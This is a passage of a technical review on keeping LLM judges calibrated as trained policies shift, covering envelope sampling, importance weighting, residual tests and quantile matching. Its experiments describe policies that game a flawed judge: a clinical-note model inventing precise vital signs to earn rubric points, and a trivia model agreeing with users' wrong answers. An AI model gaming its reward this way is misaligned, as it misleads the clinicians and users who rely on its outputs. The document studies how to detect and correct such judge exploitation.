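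The number of draws that rejection sampling discards can grow like $e^{\beta S}$. In one simulation with $\beta=2$ and $S=7$, it would need about 240,000 draws for each output kept. The alternative is to train the judge-optimized policy further, with a bonus for outputs that it rarely produces. This worked in small simulated spaces, but the most realistic version, which used the Adam optimizer on sampled gradients, reached the envelope in only 81 of 486 runs at $\beta=6$. Dandapanthula and colleagues say a version for language models has yet to be demonstrated.

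Envelope sampling also uses labels on harmless outputs, because it can't distinguish rare harmless outputs from rare harmful ones. In simulations with four bad outputs that the judge overrated by different amounts, 16 labels removed over 90% of the regret when there was one good output, but it took 64 labels when there were 13. A language model can produce far too many different texts to label individually, so envelope sampling can only help if the recalibration generalizes from labelled outputs to similar ones.

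### Two settings in which simpler choices miss the error

The appendices compare the three sources of labels in two settings. In the first, the judge overrates outputs that the base policy rarely produces, as in the example with 1% bad outputs. Labeled samples from the base policy therefore include few of them. Training against the judge makes these outputs common, so labeling samples from the judge-optimized policy reveals the error.

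In the second setting, the judge underrates the base policy's typical outputs. Suppose 90% of the base policy's answers are plain ones worth 0.9, which the judge scores at 0.2, and 10% are elaborate ones worth 0.6, which it scores correctly. Almost any base-policy label exposes this error. But after training against the judge with $\beta=20$, only 0.3% of the answers are plain, and a sample of 100 labeled answers from the judge-optimized policy has a 74% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the corrected judge will still score elaborate answers higher, and the developer won't learn that the plain ones are better.

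In theory, the envelope covers both cases because it raises the share of any answers the judge-optimized policy has made rare. If each kind of answer were a single text, about half of the envelope's labels would go to plain answers.

The second case is less certain with real text, because the envelope's weights depend on the probability of an exact text, not of a kind of text. Plain answers might be rare as a kind even though each of their thousands of possible wordings is no rarer than a wording of an elaborate answer. The envelope then wouldn't give extra weight to plain answers. Neither experiment tests this, because the judge overrates rare outputs in both.

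### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

The first experiment uses ACI-Bench, a collection of transcribed doctor-patient conversations. The policy, Qwen3-4B, writes a clinical note from each transcript. The judge, Qwen3-8B, gives the note 0 to 2 points for how completely it documents each of nine elements, such as the patient's history, the vital signs and the plan. GPT-5.6 Terra provides the true reward in place of physicians, and it checks notes for accuracy as well as completeness.

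The judge's rubric rewards notes for documenting vital signs, even if the numbers are invented. In one transcript, the doctor says only that the vital signs look normal, but the note gives a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other precise values. The judge gave this note all 18 points, while the reference model gave it a quality score of 0.5 out of 1 and counted six invented values.

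For each source of labels, Dandapanthula and colleagues obtained eight labelled notes, and GPT-5.6 Sol used them to rewrite the judge's rubric. They then trained the policy by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better output in a pair relative to the worse one. The pairs came from a fixed pool of 256 base-policy notes that the recalibrated judge had graded. The table pools three repetitions of this procedure, and each trained-policy cell covers 192 notes on held-out transcripts. A note with at least three invented vital signs counts as a severe fabrication.

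| Source of the eight labelled notes | Severe fabrications, 64 updates | Severe fabrications, 128 updates | Quality, 64 updates | Quality, 128 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 15.1% | 19.8% | 0.589 | 0.563 |
| Judge-optimized policy | 0.5% | not run | 0.680 | not run |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.666 | 0.658 |

Before training, 1.6% of the policy's notes had severe fabrications and the average quality was 0.651. Training with base-policy labels therefore made the notes worse, while training with envelope labels left their quality about the same. After 128 updates, the two policies differed in quality by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). After 32 updates, they were practically equal, so the problem would not have shown up in a short training run.

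The rewritten rubrics help explain the difference. In one repetition, the rubric based on base-policy labels included a warning against inventing vital signs, but it still allowed up to 1 point for an unsupported claim, the same score an honest note would get for reporting that the vital signs were normal. Inventing numbers therefore often didn't lower a note's score. The rubric based on envelope labels gave 0 points for any fabricated set of vital signs.

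The size of the effect is uncertain. One of the three repetitions produced 26 of the 38 severe fabrications that make up the 19.8%. In another, the counts after 64 updates were 13 of 64 notes with base-policy labels and none with envelope labels. When Dandapanthula and colleagues kept that repetition's rubrics and reran only the training, twice, the totals were 15 of 128 with base-policy labels and 10 of 128 with envelope labels, so part of the original gap came from chance in the training run.

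The model that rewrote the rubric was also told to make only changes that a labelled disagreement justified. This rule makes the comparison between sources of labels cleaner, but a developer has no reason to impose it. Otherwise, a capable model might change the rubric to forbid invented vital signs without seeing any labels.

An earlier version of the experiment, with one repetition and older models, had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.8 served as the reference and edited the rubric. Severe fabrications rose from 0.8% to 22.1% with the uncorrected judge and to 17.4% with base-policy labels, but fell to 0.2% with envelope labels. The eight envelope labels removed the most rewarded kind of fabrication but left most of the others, so 65% of the notes in that group still contained some substantive fabrication, compared with 72% before training.

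### Agreeing with a user's wrong answer

In the second experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answers trivia questions after the user has suggested a wrong answer. It can choose only between that answer and the correct one, so Dandapanthula and colleagues can compute the exact tilt without training anything, which removes the uncertainty about training. The judge is the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. The true reward is 0 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one.

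The base policy answers wrongly 3.1% of the time on the 58 questions that count toward the results. Tilting it by the uncorrected judge's scores with $\beta=4$ raises the error rate to 37.7%. Each label replaces the judge's score for one answer to one question with that answer's true reward. In the table, repeated draws of the same answer count as separate labels, and the last column gives the average number of draws needed to label all 116 answers, two per question.

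| Source of labels | Error after 64 labels | Error after 256 labels | Draws needed to cover all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 37.4% | 33.5% | over 14,000 |
| Judge-optimized policy | 22.7% | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 20.3% | 2.1% | 450 |

Base-policy labels fail because only 3% of them are for wrong answers, compared with half of the envelope's labels. The result held on three other question sets and with a smaller judge.

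The experiment confirms the theory under conditions that match its assumptions, but it gives little evidence of how much labeling the method would avoid in practice, because a developer could label all 116 answers once and skip the sampling. Repeated draws of the same answer also wouldn't need new labels. If we count only distinct answers, 58 labels reduce the error to 19.4% with the envelope and to 36.9% with the base policy.

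### How well the assumptions hold

The first assumption, that the true reward lies near the judge's scores, is easy to satisfy by making $M$ and $S$ large. In the clinical experiment, all scores run from 0 to 1, so two scores for a note can't differ by more than 1. The experiment uses $M=1$ and $S$ of at least 2, so the assumption holds automatically.

But a set this wide makes the regret bound useless. Rejection sampling keeps a share $e^{-\beta S}Z$ of its draws. With $\beta=10$, $S=2$ and 80% of the draws kept, $Z$ is about 390 million. The bound then guarantees a regret below 1 only if the recalibrated judge's error variance is under a billionth.

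In practice, Dandapanthula and colleagues adjusted $S$ for each transcript so that the sampler would keep about 80% of the notes drawn from the judge-optimized policy. The discarded notes are mostly the ones with the highest probability. The theorem motivates this filter but doesn't guarantee the result.

The second assumption is that training yields the exact tilt. An exact tilt can't make a very rare output common. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which studies image generators, shows that with rewards of 0 or 1 no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{\beta}$, in the notation used here. With $\beta=6$, an output the base policy produces once in a million samples could reach a probability of at most 0.04%, so a developer could safely leave it unlabelled.

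Real training has no such limit. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that GRPO can concentrate on one kind of high-reward output despite its KL penalty. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO, the method used in the clinical experiment, converges to a policy other than the tilt when a certain condition fails.

The clinical experiment also differs from the tilt in how it uses scores. For each transcript, it pairs the highest-scoring note with the lowest and the second highest with the second lowest, and DPO learns which note in each pair scored higher but not by how much. A strictly increasing calibration map would therefore have left the training pairs unchanged. The new rubrics helped because they changed the order of the notes. The experiment is good evidence about which notes reveal a flaw in a rubric, but it doesn't test the predicted effect of errors of a given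 size.

The third assumption is that a language model can stand in for physicians. This is fairly safe for invented vital signs, because the reference model only has to check whether a number appears in the transcript. Missing information is harder to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores for correct clinical notes and for copies with one planted error. Across eight judge designs, the flawed copy scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, with ties counted as half.

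This matters because the policies trained with envelope labels wrote shorter notes. If those notes left out important facts, the reference model could have missed many of the omissions, and the reported quality would be too high. The original judge's completeness score was slightly lower for these notes than for notes from policies trained with base-policy labels (0.852 against 0.875). That difference is within the margin of error, and a judge of this kind might not detect omissions.

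Evidence is mixed on how well such judges generally agree with clinicians. *Artificial Authority*, an overview of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test on summaries of patient records in which o3-mini agreed closely with clinicians (intraclass correlation 0.818). Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six smaller open models on German clinical texts. The models detected 13% to 90% of clinical errors, depending on the model and prompt, and the researchers concluded that such judges can't safely replace experts.

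Physicians could at least have supplied the labels for recalibration. In the test with o3-mini, they needed about 10 minutes per summary. At that rate, eight notes take 80 minutes, and the 48 notes for both main sources of labels and all three repetitions take eight hours. Grading the trained policies' notes would take 32 hours for each group of 192.

### The cost compared with iterated RLHF

Labelling the judge-optimized policy's outputs is essentially one round of iterated RLHF, the repeated labelling and retraining that Wolf and colleagues studied. Dandapanthula and colleagues regard it as the simplest form of envelope sampling because it omits only the rejection step. Both methods require an extra training run against the uncorrected judge, and full envelope sampling also requires generating the outputs that the rejection step discards.

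In the trivia experiment, the envelope covered all 116 answers in 450 draws instead of 1,055. With the smaller judge, the comparison was 450 draws to at least 3,960. These ratios probably exaggerate the benefit, because many of the missing labels were for correct answers, where the judge's scores needed little adjustment. With the smaller judge, the error after 256 labels was 2.3% for the envelope and 3.3% for the judge-optimized policy.

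In the clinical experiment, envelope sampling had no advantage. The policy trained with envelope labels wrote notes with about one more unsupported claim on average than the policy trained with judge-optimized labels, and the difference in quality was within the margin of error. Of the 24 notes each method picked for labelling, 17 were the same, which is expected when the sampler keeps 80% of what the judge-optimized policy writes. For a task like this one, a developer can skip the envelope and label the judge-optimized policy's outputs directly.

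Envelope sampling did much better in simulations where the judge overrated several bad outputs by different amounts. The judge scored four equally bad outputs 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. With $\beta=2$, training makes the first about 400 times as common as the second, so almost all labels from the judge-optimized policy go to the first. Correcting that one score left the regret above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 for the uncorrected judge. Mixing in base-policy outputs didn't help. With 64 envelope labels, the regret fell below 0.2.

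Iterated RLHF would probably expose these errors one at a time, because after each correction the policy would shift to the next most overrated output. But every round requires more labels and another training run. Wolf and colleagues collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each of their four rounds. The clinical experiment used only eight labels because a language model turned them, and the reference model's written explanations, into general rules. Wolf and colleagues instead trained a small reward model on comparisons alone. Dandapanthula and colleagues haven't yet tried their own procedure over several rounds.

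## Carrying a calibration over to another policy: reweighting and residual tests

Methods like envelope sampling, which choose outputs to label by how common training could make them, assume that the developer can still buy labels. Often the developer already has labels for an older policy's outputs, and new ones are expensive. The developer can then try to reuse the old labels by giving more weight to outputs that the new policy produces more often than the old one did. The developer also needs a way to detect when the old labels no longer suit the new policy.

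### How importance weighting works

Importance weighting turns an average over the old policy's outputs into an average over the new policy's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(x,y)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\ell$ can be any quantity that depends on the output and its label, such as the squared error of a calibration map. In practice there are three steps:

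1. Compute the probability of each labelled output under the old policy and under the new one.
2. Divide the new probability by the old one to get the output's weight.
3. Refit the map, counting each label in proportion to its weight.

In the earlier example of careful solutions and fluent bluffs, suppose 100 labelled outputs score 0.8, of which 80 are careful solutions (72 right) and 20 are bluffs (8 right). The new policy writes both kinds equally often, so the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a careful solution and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a bluff. The weighted count of right outputs is 72 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5 = 65, out of a total weight of 100. The refitted map therefore turns 0.8 into 0.65, which is correct for the new policy. This requires neither labelling new outputs nor knowing which outputs were bluffs.

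Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, estimates how many equally weighted labels would be as informative, and here it is 64. In the earlier example, where a tilt with $\beta=10$ raised the top-scoring outputs from 1% to 57%, 100 old labels have an effective sample size of about three. If the old sample contains none of those outputs, there are no labels for them to reweight.

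This gets much worse with real texts because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If the new policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely than the old policy did, the answer's weight is about 14,000.

### Retraining a reward model on the same labels

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weighting to reward models, treating overoptimization as covariate shift under a misspecified model. Covariate shift means the outputs change while people's preferences between any two texts stay the same. A misspecified model can't match those preferences exactly, so its best fit changes with the policy.

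Their reward model learns from comparisons, so the weight of a label is the product of the ratios for its two outputs. The chance that a person prefers one output to the other is the same under both policies, so it cancels. They first train the reward model on 278,496 labelled pairs from the initial policy, then train the policy on 100,000 samples. They then reweight the same pairs, retrain the reward model, and continue training the policy. They also change the KL penalty to hold the policy near its latest version, where the new reward model should be accurate, instead of near the initial one.

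A larger reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels and judged the final policies. The table gives the share of prompts on which this model rated the policy's output above a reference answer. Standard training used GRPO for the 6.9B policy and PPO for the others. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that estimates average rewards with a second network.

| Policy and task | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
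|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large and require no new labels. For Pythia 1B, three stages took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for standard training. Using GPT-4.1 nano for both the labels and the evaluation gave a similar gain, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

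But the weights probably account for little of the improvement. In a separate experiment with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the KL penalty reached 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%. These are single runs, and the two-stage result had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three seeds, so the 1.1-point difference between the last two results could easily be noise. The three-stage run did reach 71.7%.

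The weights were also nearly uniform. To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratios and raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that the new policy is a billion times less likely to write than the old one still gets a weight of 0.98, and no weight can be noticeably above 1. Ratios for long texts can be far more extreme, so the weights do vary somewhat, but the second reward model still trains on nearly the same data as the first.

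Unflattened weights worked in a toy problem where the policy chose a point in a plane. The true reward came close to its maximum after three rounds, while standard training stalled. The error bound for this method suggests why text is harder. The bound is proportional to the largest weight $W$ and shrinks with roughly the square root of the number of labels. Keeping it constant therefore takes about $W^2$ times as many labels as when the largest weight is 1, which is over 3,000 times as many for a largest weight of 57.

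### When old outputs barely overlap with new ones

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) expected reweighting to work but found that it didn't. They had five policies answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were a clone of it with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, Llama 3.1 405B, and a version instructed to give unhelpful, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the true rewards at about 16 times the price.

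Landesberg and Narayan tried to estimate each policy's average true reward using only the base policy's outputs. For the three policies that weren't clones, the raw weights gave an effective sample size below 1% of the actual sample size. Smoothing the weights by making them depend only on the judge's score raised this to between 82% and 95%. The estimates still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

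A high effective sample size means only that the weights are nearly equal. With equal weights, the estimate for every policy is the base policy's average, so the estimates can't distinguish between policies.

They blame a lack of overlap between the base outputs and those of the new policies. For each new policy, they set a threshold on the average probability per token that 90% of its own outputs pass, then measured the share of base outputs that also pass. The share was 80% for the clone, 49% for the changed prompt and 19% for the larger model. They advise against reweighting when the share is below 70%. By their formula, though, a share of 19% alone would only about double the standard error, and they report a 24-fold increase for the larger model. Most of that increase must come from very uneven weights among the outputs that pass.

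Faulty probabilities also contributed. The clone's raw effective sample size should have been 100% but was 26%, because the hosting service didn't reproduce the probabilities with which the model had written its own texts. A developer who trains the policy can compute these probabilities more reliably. Reweighting is most likely to work early in reinforcement learning, when the policy is still more like the clone than the larger model and the old labels aren't yet badly outdated.

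### Scoring new outputs and testing the residuals

New outputs are easier to obtain than new labels, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend sampling from the new policy, scoring the outputs with the judge and applying the map fitted on old labels. The map first uses a flexible regression to predict the true reward from the judge's score and the response's length, then calibrates that prediction with isotonic regression. Because the map uses length, it can rank outputs differently from the judge.

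This reduced the typical error of a policy's estimated average from 0.083 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. It put 94% of pairs of policies in the right order, compared with 91% for raw scores. With 5,000 prompts, about 250 of them (5%) labeled, it ordered 99% of pairs correctly.

The error bars improved more. A 95% confidence interval around the average raw score never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, because averaging thousands of biased scores gives a narrow interval in the wrong place. When the analysis fitted a calibration map but treated it as exact, 15% to 52% of intervals contained the true value. When it also refitted the map on resampled labels and corrected for the map's average error, about 95% did. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

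The map may still be wrong for a new policy, and for this they propose a simple test. The residual is the true reward minus the calibrated score, $R-g$. Its average under the new policy is exactly the error in the reported average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R-g].$$

The developer labels a small random sample of the new policy's outputs and tests whether the average residual differs from zero. If not, the developer keeps the old map. Otherwise, the developer refits the map or stops reporting absolute scores for that policy.

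The clone, the changed prompt and the larger model all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31, so its calibrated scores were far too high, although it still ranked last. In a separate test on code, GPT-4o-mini failed when it judged its own programs, with an average residual of −0.065.

None of these policies had trained against the judge. The unhelpful policy wrote bad answers on purpose but didn't try to make them score well. The experiment therefore shows that the test detects a large failure, but it gives little evidence of how soon the test would detect a policy that is learning to exploit the judge.

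Errors can also cancel in the average, as they probably did between hard and easy problems for Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge. Landesberg and Narayan suggest averaging the residuals within each of ten score ranges, which helps if the errors that cancel fall in different ranges.

For training, a developer can use the same labels to compare the residuals of outputs with positive and negative advantages on the same prompt. The average residual is the wrong quantity to test because a constant residual does no harm, and because the average can be zero even when residuals are negative for the outputs that training reinforces. If the reinforced outputs have clearly lower residuals, the judge is overrating the kind of output that the policy will soon produce more often.

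### Correcting a pass rate with sensitivity and specificity

Some judges only accept or reject. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of right outputs that the judge accepts. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge accepts a share

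$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a pass rate of 0.60 implies a true success rate of (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50.

The correction still works under label shift because sensitivity is measured only on right outputs and specificity only on wrong ones, and label shift changes only the proportions of the two. Suppose the success rate rises to 0.80. The judge then accepts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78 of the outputs, and the formula gives (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.80. A calibration map fitted at the old rate gives accepted outputs a value of 0.75 and rejected ones 0.125, so its estimate would instead be 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.61.

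Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this on 9,999 human preferences. When right answers made up 30% or 70% of the calibration labels instead of the true 51%, their own map was off by 0.14, while the formula's average error stayed below 0.007. Without such a mismatch, their map was far more precise, with intervals of ±0.015 compared with ±0.135 for the formula. The formula is less precise partly because it divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, about 0.41 in that test, which magnifies every error in the inputs, and partly because it uses only the verdict and ignores how confident the judge was.

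Reinforcement learning can break the correction by making wrong outputs more convincing. If specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5 while sensitivity stays at 0.9 and true success stays at 0.50, the judge accepts 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 of the outputs. With the old specificity, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.67. The developer would report a 17-point improvement for a policy that hasn't improved. If specificity fell to 0.1, the formula would give a success rate of 100%.

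The formula fails even under the ideal exponential tilt, where a calibrated score stays accurate. In the earlier example, 60% of outputs scored 0.2 and 40% scored 0.8, and training raised the success rate from 44% to 61%. A judge that accepts the outputs scored 0.8 has a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.86 before training. Afterwards it accepts 69% of outputs, and the formula estimates a success rate of 93% instead of 61%, because the tilt has changed both error rates. A developer can't tell from the scores alone whether a change is closer to label shift or to the tilt.

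### An audit of maps moved between tasks

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new distribution from unlabelled outputs without further assumptions. Suppose all the new outputs look alike and get the same score. The unlabelled data would be identical whether a quarter of the outputs were right or three quarters were. Any method would therefore give the same estimate in both cases, and it would be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

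They then measured how often calibration transfers in practice, using 13 judges, eight kinds of task and answers from two small models. Each of the 1,176 transfers fitted a calibration map on one task and tested it on another. The table covers the main 448, where the raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414.

| Map | Average change in Brier score | Transfers where it did worse than raw scores |
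|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, old task, reweighted | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with a label-shift correction | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling, old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Reweighting changed nothing, for the same reason as in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment. A simple classifier could tell the two tasks' questions apart almost perfectly, so after clipping, the weights were practically equal. In a synthetic test with enough overlap, the same code reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the exact weights did. The label-shift correction also worked on synthetic label shift but made results worse on real tasks.

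Temperature scaling probably transfers better than Platt scaling because it has no shift parameter that could absorb the old task's success rate. Agnihotri and Kapoor's single fit on mathematics helped one judge on every other task but hurt the other judge, which is also consistent with the view that Platt scaling transfers unreliably.

The success with 16 labels is modest, however. The best map in the table ends at a Brier score of 0.243, while a judge that gives every answer 0.5 gets 0.250. Most of these judges were small, with up to 7 billion parameters, and stated their confidence as a number in text. They were very overconfident and had an average AUROC of 0.61. Temperature scaling mostly moved their scores toward 0.5, which improved their calibration but gave a policy hardly any more to learn from. The audit's failure rates also don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because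 the audit changes the task, while reinforcement learning changes the answers to the same task.

Afrin and Shihab also tested a common warning sign, the difference in accuracy between old and new outputs. Its correlation with the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 for the second model's answers.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

Fine-tuned judges lose accuracy that no calibration map can restore. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from four older, weaker models and tested them on answers from five newer, stronger ones. Each test paired a right and a wrong answer by the same model to a competition mathematics problem. The judge saw the pair in both orders and had to pick the right answer both times.

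All nine judges, built from three base models and three training methods, did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Outdated training may not explain the whole drop, because Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. A cleaner comparison keeps the test answers fixed and changes the judge. On the same stronger models' answers, judges trained on such answers beat judges trained on weaker models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

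The retrained judges remained usable on the old answers, losing at most 3.3 points and gaining at most 2.1. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers worked about as well as starting over for two of the three base models, and fell 3.3 points short for the third. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on problems that weren't in their training data, in one case by 10.2 points. So new prompts can make a judge outdated, just as a new policy can.

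The drop of a few points is small compared with the reversal that Lin and colleagues measured after 128 steps of training. The newer models in this study were better at mathematics, but nobody had trained them to score well with these judges.

### Intervals in place of single scores

Conformal prediction gives each output a range of plausible true ratings. In its simplest form, a developer labels 100 outputs, computes the distance between the judge's score and the label for each one, and takes the 91st smallest distance. If that distance is 0.8 on a five-point scale, an output scored 3.6 gets the interval from 2.8 to 4.4. At least 90% of such intervals contain the true rating if the labelled and new outputs are exchangeable, which SetGRPO's guarantee also requires.

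*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds intervals of this kind for judge ratings and leaves distribution shift as an open question. *SCOPE* (2026) shows how the guarantee fails under such a shift. It sets a threshold for when to trust a judge's comparisons, with a target error rate of 10%. When the threshold was set on an easy benchmark, the error rate on a harder one reached 20%. When it was set on the harder benchmark, the error rate on the easier one was 3.5% to 6.7%, so the threshold was stricter than necessary.

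Weighted versions fix this in theory, using the same probability ratios as before, but they have the same problem with long texts. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* computes the weights from a structured description of each input, chosen to explain the judge's errors, instead of from the full text. Two policies' outputs can overlap in such a description even if they share no sentences. In the paper's tests, the intervals came closer to their stated reliability when the model, the response policy or the topic changed. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses these intervals during reinforcement learning to build rewards for unlabelled outputs. However, the weights can correct only for features included in the description, so it would have to capture tricks such as the fake refusals.

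### What the checks cost in labels

Checks that use no labels can find some problems but can't show that a calibration map is still right. A developer can measure the overlap between policies from their token probabilities, or count how many new scores fall outside the range of the labelled scores. Landesberg and Narayan raise a warning when more than 5% of new scores fall outside that range.

All the other checks need labels from the new policy, and most of the label counts below come from standard sample-size formulas. They assume a 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detection for checks that are tests, and residuals with a standard deviation of 0.3.

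| Check | Labels |
|---|---|
| Average residual, to detect an error of 0.10 | about 70 |
| Average residual, to detect an error of 0.05 | about 280 |
| A fall in specificity from 0.7 to 0.5, if half the outputs are right | about 90 |
| The same fall, if 90% of the outputs are right | about 450 |
| True success rate near 0.5, to within 0.05, from labels alone | about 380 |
| The same, from the judge's pass rate and the sensitivity and specificity formula | about 640 |

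Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy for the residual test, which is enough for errors of roughly 0.06 to 0.12. Splitting the residuals into ten score ranges requires about ten times as many labels. Checking specificity takes more labels as the policy improves, because only wrong outputs provide information about it.

The last two rows show that, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, labelling the new policy's outputs directly takes fewer labels than using the formula. Direct labelling also doesn't assume stable error rates. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven current judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena for the correction to beat human labels alone. The formula saves labels when one labelled set is used for many policies, but that is also when the error rates are most likely to have changed. Lee and colleagues also give a case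 where 200 labels suffice for an interval shorter than 0.1, but the estimated success rate in that case is zero, and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero.

Afrin and Shihab derived a certificate that rejects a transferred map only when its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. Even with 1,024 labels from each task, it rejected only 13% of the maps whose error exceeded a limit of 0.10. They conclude that a developer with only a few labels should use them to refit the map.

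A developer has to repeat the check during reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues' predictor still ranked proposals well at step 16, so a test at the start would have shown no problem. Four residual tests at 100 labels each require 400 labels, which the developer can reuse to refit the map or retrain the judge.

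## Updating the score scale continuously during training

A developer who keeps labelling outputs during training can update the calibration map after every label instead of at intervals. Many training programs also rescale rewards at every step using only the judge's scores, which adds no labelling cost. This keeps the rewards in a convenient range whether or not the judge is still right. The code for the two methods can look almost the same, but only the one that uses fresh labels can correct the judge's scores.

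### Streaming quantile matching

Quantile matching, which lines up the judge's percentiles with the humans', is easy to update. On a five-point scale, the streaming version that Subasic and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. The developer keeps ten counts: how many labelled outputs got each judge score, and how many got each human rating.
2. Each new labelled output adds one to a judge count and one to a human count.
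3. The updated shares give the new map.

If the scores aren't whole numbers, the 1985 P² algorithm can track their quantiles without storing every score. A variant of the method counts the judge's probability for each possible score instead of only its final answer.

Subasic and colleagues used 62,621 judgements by GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller judges. They set aside 30% of the data for testing and replayed the rest one label at a time. The table shows medians over all combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. The raw values are calculated from the improvements they report.

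| Map | Average error, in points | Distance from the human score distribution | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw judge) | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| The same, with score probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Straight line, fitted to pairs of scores | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Straight line, fitted to the two distributions | 0.67 | 0.32 | 47% |
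| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Quantile matching is clearly better only at reproducing the shape of the distribution. Its error is only 0.02 points lower than that of a straight line fitted to pairs, and isotonic regression gives slightly more exact matches.

The method needs few labels. Stopping after 200 labels gave results typically 5% to 6% worse than the best point in the same run, and stopping after 100 gave results about 9% worse. Both fixed limits beat five rules for detecting when the map had stopped improving.

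However, these streams came from fixed datasets, so no policy was changing while the map was updating. The running counts also give every label the same weight. After 200 labels from the base policy and 50 from the current one, four-fifths of the labels behind the map still come from the base policy. A developer could count only the latest 50 labels, but the map would be noisier.

### Matching new scores to old ratings

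Quantile matching assumes that the judge's scores and the human ratings describe the same outputs. Because it never pairs individual scores with ratings, a developer may be tempted to break this assumption by replacing the judge's scores with thousands of new ones, which are easy to generate, while keeping the old human ratings.

Suppose that on the base policy's outputs, the judge's scores are spread evenly from 2 to 5 and the human ratings evenly from 1.5 to 4.5. The averages are 3.5 and 3.0, and the right map subtracts 0.5. After training, the judge's scores are spread evenly from 4 to 5. Several things could have happened:

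| What happened | Average judge score | True average | Average with the original map | Average after rematching to the old ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (base policy) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The outputs improved | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| The policy learned to please the judge | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| The outputs got worse but please the judge | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Rematching always gives an average of 3.0 because it maps any new scores onto the old range of ratings. This hides both real improvement and inflation of the judge's scores. The original map is wrong in the last two cases, but its average rises by a full point, which might prompt someone to read the outputs. Distinguishing the three outcomes requires labels on the new outputs.

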